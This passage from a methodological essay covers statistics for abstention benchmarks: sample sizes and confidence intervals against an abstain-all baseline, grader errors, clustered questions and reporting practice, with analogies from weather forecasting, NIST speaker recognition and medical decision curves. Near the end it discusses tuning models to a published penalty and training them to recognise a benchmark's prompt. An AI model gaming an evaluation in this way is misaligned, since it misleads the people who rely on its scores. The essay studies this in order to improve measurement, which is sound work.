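| Plain accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy on abstaining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
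| c@1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstain accuracy | 1 − a | 0 | 1 |
| Distributional Correctness Score | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Penalised score | 0 | −L | 1 |

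## How many questions does it take to show that a system beats the baseline?

A few dozen questions can be enough if a system scores far above the baseline, but confirming a narrow lead under a heavy penalty can take more than ten thousand. Grading mistakes can create or erase a narrow lead, and adding questions doesn't correct them.

### The margin of error

A test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and a different selection would have given the system a different score. Under a penalty rule, this affects only one side of the comparison. Abstain-all scores 0 on every question, so it scores exactly 0 on any selection, and all the uncertainty is in the system's own score. (If the rule also gives credit for declining unanswerable items, the baseline scores u, which is just as exact when the designers fix the number of such items in advance.)

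Suppose a system answers a share C of questions correctly and a share W wrongly. Each question earns 1 point with probability C, −L with probability W and 0 otherwise. The average score is C − LW and the average squared score is C + L²W, so the variance per question is

C + L²W − (C − LW)².

The standard error is √(variance / n), where n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it next to every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the average score is m, the interval excludes 0 when n is greater than 1.96² × variance / m².

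The systems in the table all get 30% of questions right and average 0.03.

| Penalty | Wrong answers | 95% interval with 500 questions | Questions for the interval to exclude 0 | Questions for an 80% chance of excluding 0 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 27% | 0.03 ± 0.066 | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.03 ± 0.092 | 4,700 | 9,700 |
| 9 | 3% | 0.03 ± 0.145 | 11,600 | 23,800 |

The fourth column assumes that the system scores exactly 0.03 on the test. It might score a little more or less, so a test of that size would detect the lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions, by the usual sample-size formula that Miller gives.

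With a penalty of 9, almost all the uncertainty comes from the wrong answers. On 500 questions, the system should get on average 150 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a total of 150 − 135 = 15 points. The number of wrong answers could easily be 11 or 19 by chance, and a change of four moves the total by 36 points. The margin is also small, since 90.9% of the system's answers are right and it needs 90% to break even. Converting the scores to the 0-to-1 scale doesn't help, because it shrinks the margin and the standard error by the same factor.

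The next table applies this to results from earlier sections. Moon calculated the interval for OLMo 3.1 by repeatedly resampling the questions, and the other intervals come from the variance formula.

| | Questions | Penalty | Score | 95% interval |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.027 to 0.069 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning, AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 1 | 0.002 | −0.015 to 0.019 |
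| Grok 4, SimpleQA, penalty unstated | 4,326 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, short factual questions | 500 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1, rescored | 3,000 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

The intervals for Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 4 Carbon are entirely above 0. The other three results are too close to call. (Grok 4's true interval is somewhat narrower, because Kalai and colleagues averaged two replies to each question.)

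Repeating a test on the same questions shows how much a model's replies vary, but not how much the choice of questions matters. Jackson and colleagues score each model on a single run because ten repeated runs of a sample of models, all on the same questions, had standard deviations below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.011, at least twice as large.

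The formula also fails when a system gives very few wrong answers. Suppose that, with a penalty of 9, a system answers 20 questions, all correctly, and abstains on 480. The formula gives 0.04 ± 0.017, which looks safely above 0. But a system that is right 90% of the time when it answers, and so only ties with abstain-all, has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. That chance falls below 2.5% only after 36 correct answers in a row. An exact binomial test on the attempted questions avoids this problem.

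### Grading errors

At a penalty of 9, marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the total by 10 points, because the system loses the point it earned and another nine. Marking an abstention as wrong lowers it by nine. The system with 150 right answers and 15 wrong ones leads by 15 points, so two correct answers marked wrong would put it below abstain-all. At a penalty of 1, a system with a 15-point lead would still be ahead after seven such mistakes.

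Grading mistakes in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a grader marks 1% of correct answers wrong and 1% of wrong answers correct. This system has ten times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so it loses much more than it gains. Its average falls by 10 × (0.003 − 0.0003) = 0.027, nearly the whole margin of 0.03. Adding questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this error.

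Real graders make mistakes at about this rate. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the automatic grader's SimpleQA verdicts and disagreed with two. They also had a third annotator answer 1,000 questions after two others had agreed on the reference answers. The automatic grader marked 56 of the new answers wrong, but only 13 were the annotator's own mistakes. Another 15 were correct answers the grader had misjudged, and 28 came from problems with the questions or reference answers, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. At a penalty of 9, the annotator would score 0.44 as graded, and 0.87 if only the 13 real mistakes counted as wrong.

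Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have such problems. This limits how heavy a penalty the test can support. If the grader marked a system with perfect knowledge wrong on all of those questions, its break-even penalty would be 97/3, or about 32. At the penalty of 100 that some researchers have used, that system would score below one that never answers.

How strictly the grader treats numbers also affects the score. For the revised question set *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) gave the grader a range of acceptable values for many numerical answers, so a reply of 8,333 now counts as correct when the reference answer is 8,282. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. The model attempts almost every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and about 2% of its replies must have changed from wrong to correct. This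 adds about 0.04 to the penalised score at a penalty of 1 and 0.19 at a penalty of 9.

Graders can also disagree about whether a reply is an answer. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each reply ten times and examined the replies whose verdicts varied most. In one case, the question asked how many years a character in *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but the system replied that the show never gives an exact number. One grader could reasonably call this an abstention, worth 0, and another a false statement about the show, worth −L.

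Moon measured this kind of disagreement on about 3,300 replies. Two language-model graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention 97.5% of the time. When both treated a reply as an attempt, they agreed on whether it was correct 98.2% of the time. A simpler program, which looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence and matched answers against a list, agreed with the main grader 93.8% of the time on abstention and 92.9% of the time on correctness.

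If 2.5% of all replies changed from abstentions to wrong answers, the score would fall by 0.225 at a penalty of 9. Grading disagreements usually run in both directions, so the actual effect should be smaller, but it can still be large. For one version of OLMo 3 at a penalty of 3, switching from the language-model grader to the phrase search lowered the score from −0.27 to −0.54, with the content of the answers held fixed. At penalties of 3 and 9, changing the grades of two or three of each model's 500 replies would have erased the difference between Moon's two methods of getting models to abstain.

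The usual standard error doesn't account for the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt, so including this uncertainty would make intervals two to three times as wide. Those figures come from grading tasks about safety and ideology, and short factual answers probably leave less room for judgment.

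Heavy penalties do make some checking quick. In the 500-question example, only about 15 replies are marked wrong, so a person can read them all. The person should also check a sample of the other replies, because correcting only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it.

### Questions that share a topic or source

The variance formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some SimpleQA questions are closely related. Haas and colleagues found 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and they had to remove 28.5% of the original set so that no two questions shared a reference page. A system that guessed wrongly on all 119 would lose about 0.25 from its average score at a penalty of 9. The formula would count this single gap in the system's knowledge as 119 separate pieces of evidence.

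If the questions come in groups of m, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how similar scores are within a group. It is 0 if questions in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same score. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 11,600 questions needed in the earlier example become about 22,000.

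Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the test results. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score. The evaluator then adds up these products, counting each pair twice, and divides by the square of the number of questions. Adding the result to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the clustered one. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

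Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested ordinary 95% intervals on school mathematics problems written from templates, where versions of the same template differ in their names and numbers. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's accuracy varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When each test had ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the intervals contained the true accuracy only 51% of the time.

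Instead of using clustered errors, an evaluator can resample by group. This means repeatedly building new versions of the test by drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. In Qiu's experiment, this raised the intervals' coverage from 51% to 85%. Resampling fails when there are very few groups. On a programming benchmark, coverage was 53% when all the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one, since a single group leaves nothing to resample. Estimating ρ from other questions or from earlier models' results, and widening the ordinary interval to match, brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the same kinds of test.

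Qiu's figures are for accuracy, and ρ may differ for penalised scores. When the penalty is heavy, ρ depends mostly on whether a system's wrong answers occur together.

A shared label doesn't always call for a correction. If every version of AA-Omniscience has the same mix of topics, differences between topics don't add sampling error. Qiu found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from test to test, and 99% when it stayed fixed. Even with a fixed mix of topics, questions drawn from the same document might add sampling error.

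### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems with each other is different from comparing each with abstain-all, because both scores now have sampling error. If the systems answered the same questions, their errors are also related, since a selection of questions that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired test allows for this by calculating the difference between the two scores on each question and finding the standard error of the average difference. Miller gives an equivalent formula,

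SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions. If system B is abstain-all, SE_B is 0 and the formula reduces to system A's own standard error. Comparison with the baseline therefore needs only the system's own interval.

Suppose two systems each get 30% of 2,000 questions right, but A gets 3% wrong and B gets 2% wrong. At a penalty of 9, A scores 0.03 ± 0.07 and B scores 0.12 ± 0.06. B clearly beats abstain-all and A may not, but this doesn't show that B is better than A. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference is 0.09 ± 0.094, which just includes 0. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval is 0.09 ± 0.067, and B's lead is clear. At this penalty, a correlation that high would mean that A also gave wrong answers to about half of the questions B got wrong.

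Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test to assess whether their consistency check improved a model's score. The test randomly swaps the scores with and without the check on individual questions, many thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is as large as the real one. At a stated penalty of 1, the check raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.03, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000. The test could detect such a small gain partly because both conditions used the same pair of responses to each question, which removed much of the random variation between them.

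## How should benchmarks report the baseline?

A benchmark should print the abstain-all score next to the scores of real systems. It should also publish enough counts for readers to redo the comparison with their own penalty and mix of questions. Weather forecasters, speech researchers and medical statisticians have long compared their systems with trivial strategies, and benchmarks can use their formulas with little change.

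### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. Usually twice a day, he predicted whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were correct, according to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of those occasions, so always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

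Gilbert and others proposed better measures within months. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

Always saying "no tornado" scores 0 on this measure, and so does always saying "tornado".

Meteorologists now use a more general formula, the skill score. *Forecast verification*, a reference website written by meteorologists, gives it as

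skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score).

A skill score gives 0 to a forecast that does only as well as the reference and 1 to a perfect one. If the score is the number of correct forecasts and the reference is "no tornado" every time, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. But if the reference is random forecasting with the same number of tornado warnings, the skill is +0.36, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a short page that works through the standard scores. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher names the reference. According to *Forecast verification*, random chance is usually not the best reference, and the long-term average or the most recent observation may be better.

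### The cost of ignoring the recording

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. A system receives a recording and has to decide whether a particular person is speaking in it. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2024) defines the cost of a system's mistakes as

cost = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa.

P_miss is the share of true matches that the system rejects, and P_fa is the share of non-matches that it accepts (false alarms). P_target is the assumed probability that the person is present, and the two C terms are the penalties for the two kinds of mistake.

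NIST then divides this by the lowest cost a system could get without processing the recording, by always accepting or always rejecting. With both mistakes costing 1 and P_target set to 0.01, always rejecting costs only 0.01, so the normalised cost is

P_miss + 99 × P_fa.

A system that rejects everyone has a normalised cost of exactly 1. Suppose another system misses 20% of the true matches and accepts 1% of the non-matches. Its raw cost is only 0.0119, but its normalised cost is 1.19, so it does worse than rejecting everyone without using the recording. Cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring its normalised cost down to about 0.30.

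NIST repeats the calculation with P_target at 0.005 and averages the two results. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports updated cost parameters for the 2024 round, but readers can still tell immediately from a published cost whether a system beat the trivial strategy.

### Treating nobody and treating everybody

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which measures whether a medical test or prediction model leads to better decisions. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain it in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A doctor first chooses a threshold t, the lowest probability of disease at which intervening is worthwhile. The net benefit of using the test is then

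net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so a false positive costs a ninth of what a true positive earns. The decision curve plots net benefit at every reasonable threshold, with one line for treating nobody, which always scores 0, and another for treating everybody.

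Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer, which 10% of the men in the example have. The test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. The formula gives these net benefits for doing a biopsy on the men it flags:

| Threshold | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
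| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, a doctor does better by skipping the test and biopsying everyone. Above about 31%, biopsying no one would be best, but Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds over 20% unreasonable for this disease and leave them off the plot.

If we replace "treat" with "answer", net benefit becomes the penalised score with L = t/(1 − t). Treating nobody corresponds to abstaining on everything, and treating everybody to answering everything. Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating nobody when the share of patients with a predicted risk above t who have the disease is itself above t. Likewise, a system beats abstain-all when its selective accuracy is above t.

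Finley's forecasts, with 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, look somewhat better by the same reasoning. They beat never warning anyone if one correct warning outweighs more than about 2.6 false alarms. They also beat constant warnings unless catching a tornado outweighs more than about 117 false alarms. They lost to "no tornado" on accuracy because accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad.

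Medical guidance now favours these plots. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend four essential things to report, including a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve. They consider a model potentially useful only if it beats both treating everyone and treating nobody. In one example, they tested a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.44, far above the 0 for treating nobody but only slightly above the 0.43 for giving everyone the more extensive surgery. Readers could easily miss that small margin if the plot left out the line for treating everyone.

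### Which rows to print

Benchmarks that test abstention need a row for abstain-all and a row for the tested model when it is made to answer every question. Multiple-choice benchmarks also need a row for random guessing. The table shows how this might look for the earlier 100-question example, where half the questions are unanswerable and declining one of those earns a point. It assumes each question has five choices and the model would get 38 right if it had to answer them all. The last column gives no credit for declining and counts every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

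| | Answerable: right / wrong / abstained | Unanswerable: answered / declined | Score | Rescaled score | Break-even penalty |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| The system | 36 / 9 / 5 | 20 / 30 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Same model, answering all | 38 / 12 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 0.38 | −0.24 | 0.61 |
| Random guessing (on average) | 10 / 40 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.11 |
| Abstain-all | 0 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |

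The row for answering every question shows that the model gains 28 points by choosing which questions to decline. Without that row, a reader couldn't tell how much of the model's score comes from what it knows and how much from declining well.

Designers can calculate the abstain-all score from the scoring rule, but they should also run an abstaining system through their grader. Zhu and colleagues did this and found that τ-bench rewards an agent that does nothing.

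### Rescaling the score

The rescaled column is a skill score with abstain-all as the reference:

rescaled score = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀),

where S is the system's score, S₀ is the abstain-all score and S_max is the highest possible score. The system's 0.66 becomes (0.66 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.32, meaning that it earned about a third of the points that were available above the baseline. The best of the original systems on SQuAD 2.0, with 66.3 points against a baseline of 48.9, gets 0.34. GPT-5's 30% on the τ-bench airline tasks becomes −0.13.

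Rescaling also removes the confusion between scoring scales. The earlier score of 0.70 at a threshold of 0.75 becomes (0.70 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.2, which is its value on the penalty scale. Rescaling doesn't change a penalised score when declining earns no credit, because the baseline is already 0 and the maximum is 1.

The rescaling formula becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the maximum. If 190 of 200 questions are unanswerable, one more correct reply raises the original score by 0.005 and the rescaled score by 0.1. If every question is unanswerable, the formula divides by zero. Benchmarks should therefore report the number of points available above the baseline next to the rescaled score.

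Medical statisticians disagree about a similar adjustment. Dividing net benefit by the prevalence of the disease gives it a maximum of 1, which makes studies of different populations easier to compare. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object because a model's usefulness depends partly on prevalence. The objection applies to abstention too, since a reader can't tell from a rescaled score of 0.32 whether the test had many answerable questions or few. This is a reason to print the original score as well.

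### Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions

Rescaling doesn't make a score independent of the share of unanswerable questions, u. The system in the example scores 0.72 on answerable questions and 0.60 on unanswerable ones. For any other mix, its overall score is

(1 − u) × 0.72 + u × 0.60.

| Unanswerable share u | The system | Abstain-all | Rescaled score |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
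| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.88 |

The system's own score hardly changes, but the system goes from 61 points above the baseline to 18 points below it. It ties with the baseline when u is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.40), or about 64%, where 0.40 is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. Someone who knows roughly how often users ask unanswerable questions can work this out from the two separate scores, but not from the combined score of 0.66.

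The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can matter even more when errors are penalized. With L = 3 and no credit for declining, this system scored −0.51 on the test. It averages 0.72 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.18 on answerable questions and −3 × 0.40 = −1.2 on unanswerable ones. In a product where only 5% of questions are unanswerable, it would score 0.95 × 0.18 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.11, and users would be better off with it than without it.

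This re-weighting assumes that users' unanswerable questions are about as hard to recognise as those in the test. That may be false, as SQuAD 2.0 showed that systems detected automatically generated unanswerable questions much more easily than human-written ones. Separate scores for each type of unanswerable question would help. *Forecast verification* similarly recommends splitting weather results by season or region, because pooled results can hide differences and favour the conditions with the most data. It also warns that each group must be large enough to give a trustworthy result.

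### A curve over penalties, and the counts behind it

A single penalty suits only some readers, so a benchmark should plot the penalised score over a range of penalties. If the replies stay fixed, each system's plot is a straight line that starts at the system's accuracy at zero penalty and falls by its share of wrong answers for each unit of penalty. The plot should mark the break-even penalty, where this line crosses the abstain-all line.

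On such a plot for AA-Omniscience, the lines for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would cross at a penalty of about 0.5, and Fable's would reach 0 at a much lower penalty than Carbon's. A reader who knows how heavily to penalize errors can see which model to prefer and whether either is worth using.

Designers should choose the range of penalties before they see the results. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and Van Calster and colleagues judged the model over that range. Designers of a legal or medical benchmark could similarly ask lawyers or doctors to suggest a range.

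The straight line is valid only if the model was not told the penalty. If it was told, its replies may change with the penalty, so the evaluator has to rerun the test at each penalty and plot the separate results. Evaluators should therefore report with every published score whether the prompt gave the scoring rule, and quote the wording if it did. For tests that do state a rule, Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

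Readers can calculate everything in this section for a given set of replies from five raw counts: right, wrong and abstained for answerable questions, and answered and declined for unanswerable ones. The evaluator also has to say what counts as an abstention. When Moon graded one model's replies, a language model that judged the content of each reply classed 20% as abstentions, but a search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found only 1%. It is good practice to publish the judge's accuracy, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for AbstentionBench. Their judge was right about 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled, so its counts are approximate.

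### What benchmarks and checklists do now

Recent benchmarks report different parts of this. Artificial Analysis publishes enough data for readers to calculate each model's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, though its figures combine partially correct answers with abstentions. The leaderboard describes a score of 0 as equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It doesn't mention that a system that never answers would also get 0, which could be added in one sentence.

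AbstentionBench's headline figure is still recall, on which abstain-all gets a perfect score. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues do better by reporting separate accuracies, the scores of trivial agents, and how often an agent correctly declines one task in a pair when it completed the other. An agent that always refuses has no pairs with a completed task, so it can't get a good score on the last measure.

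*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, reports results for an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and then stops. That agent passed none of the 397 tasks. A baseline of 0 is still worth printing because τ-bench shows that readers can't take it for granted.

Moon's study comes closest to a full report. It compares models with abstain-all at several thresholds, includes forced answers, tests prompts with and without the rule, and gives results on two scales. But it is a research paper on small models, and few people use such papers to choose a chatbot.

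General checklists for benchmark quality only partly cover trivial strategies. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. The design criteria include reporting the metric's lowest and highest possible values, human performance and random performance, but none covers a system that never answers. For a test of free-form questions with a penalty of 1, a designer could meet the criteria on range and random performance by reporting a minimum of −100, a maximum of 100 and a random score of about −100, without reporting that a system that never answers scores 0.

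In their checklist for agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues ask designers to make success by random guessing unlikely and to prevent agents from passing by making trivial changes to a database. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found shortcomings in how all ten reported results. *MultiVerse*'s developers assessed their benchmark against this checklist and included its do-nothing result in the assessment. It met 28 of the 33 items that apply, the most of the six benchmarks compared. The ranking deserves some caution because it comes from a self-assessment, but the example suggests that checklists can lead developers to publish do-nothing results.

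### Clutter, single numbers and gaming

A forced-answer row for every model would double the length of already crowded leaderboards and require another run of the whole test for each model. The abstain-all and random-guessing baselines need much less space and computation, since each is the same for every model on a fixed test and can appear as a line across a chart. Forced-answer results could go in a downloadable file with the raw counts. If the extra runs are too expensive, a random sample of the questions would still give a rough estimate of the model's forced-answer score.

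People adopt benchmarks that produce one number. Developers put that number in announcements, and customers rarely read the appendix, so benchmarks should build the baseline into the number as its reference point. NIST's main result is a single number, even though it averages two sets of costs and several groups of recordings, and anyone can compare it with the baseline of 1.

A leaderboard can likewise rank systems by rescaled score at one declared penalty and put the break-even penalty in the next column. On a test without credit for declining, those two numbers usually determine the whole line. With a score of S at a penalty of 1 and a break-even penalty of B, the share of wrong answers is S/(B − 1). For Gemini 4 Carbon that is 0.54/12, or 4.5%, and adding 0.54 gives about 58.5% right. (The calculation fails only when S is 0 and B is 1.)

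The third objection is that developers can tune a model to any penalty a benchmark publishes. The penalty is meant to encourage some of this tuning. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if using the correct probabilities gives the best expected result, and net benefit meets this condition. The penalised score does too, so a developer can't raise a model's expected score at a stated penalty above the score Chow's rule would give with the true probabilities. F1 lacks this protection, and was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the review's main tests.

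Tuning a model to one penalty can still mislead people who face a different one. A model that always answers when it is 51% sure suits a leaderboard with L = 1 but would be a poor source of drug doses. NIST publishes its cost parameters in advance, but teams submit a number for each recording that expresses the strength of the evidence for a match, rather than a yes-or-no decision, and NIST applies the thresholds itself. A language-model benchmark could similarly collect a forced answer and a probability for each question, then score them at many penalties. This would reward good probability estimates instead of one well-chosen cutoff. It wouldn't show whether the model declines when it should, so it can only supplement a test in which the model decides whether to answer.

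Developers might also train a model to recognise the benchmark's prompt. Keeping some questions private doesn't prevent this, although it does help to detect memorised answers. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. Varying the wording of the rule is a better check. Moon's OLMo 3 model, trained at two thresholds, answered almost nothing when the prompt stated a threshold of 75%. When the prompt instead described penalties equivalent to thresholds between 50% and 80%, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions and didn't answer fewer as the penalty grew.
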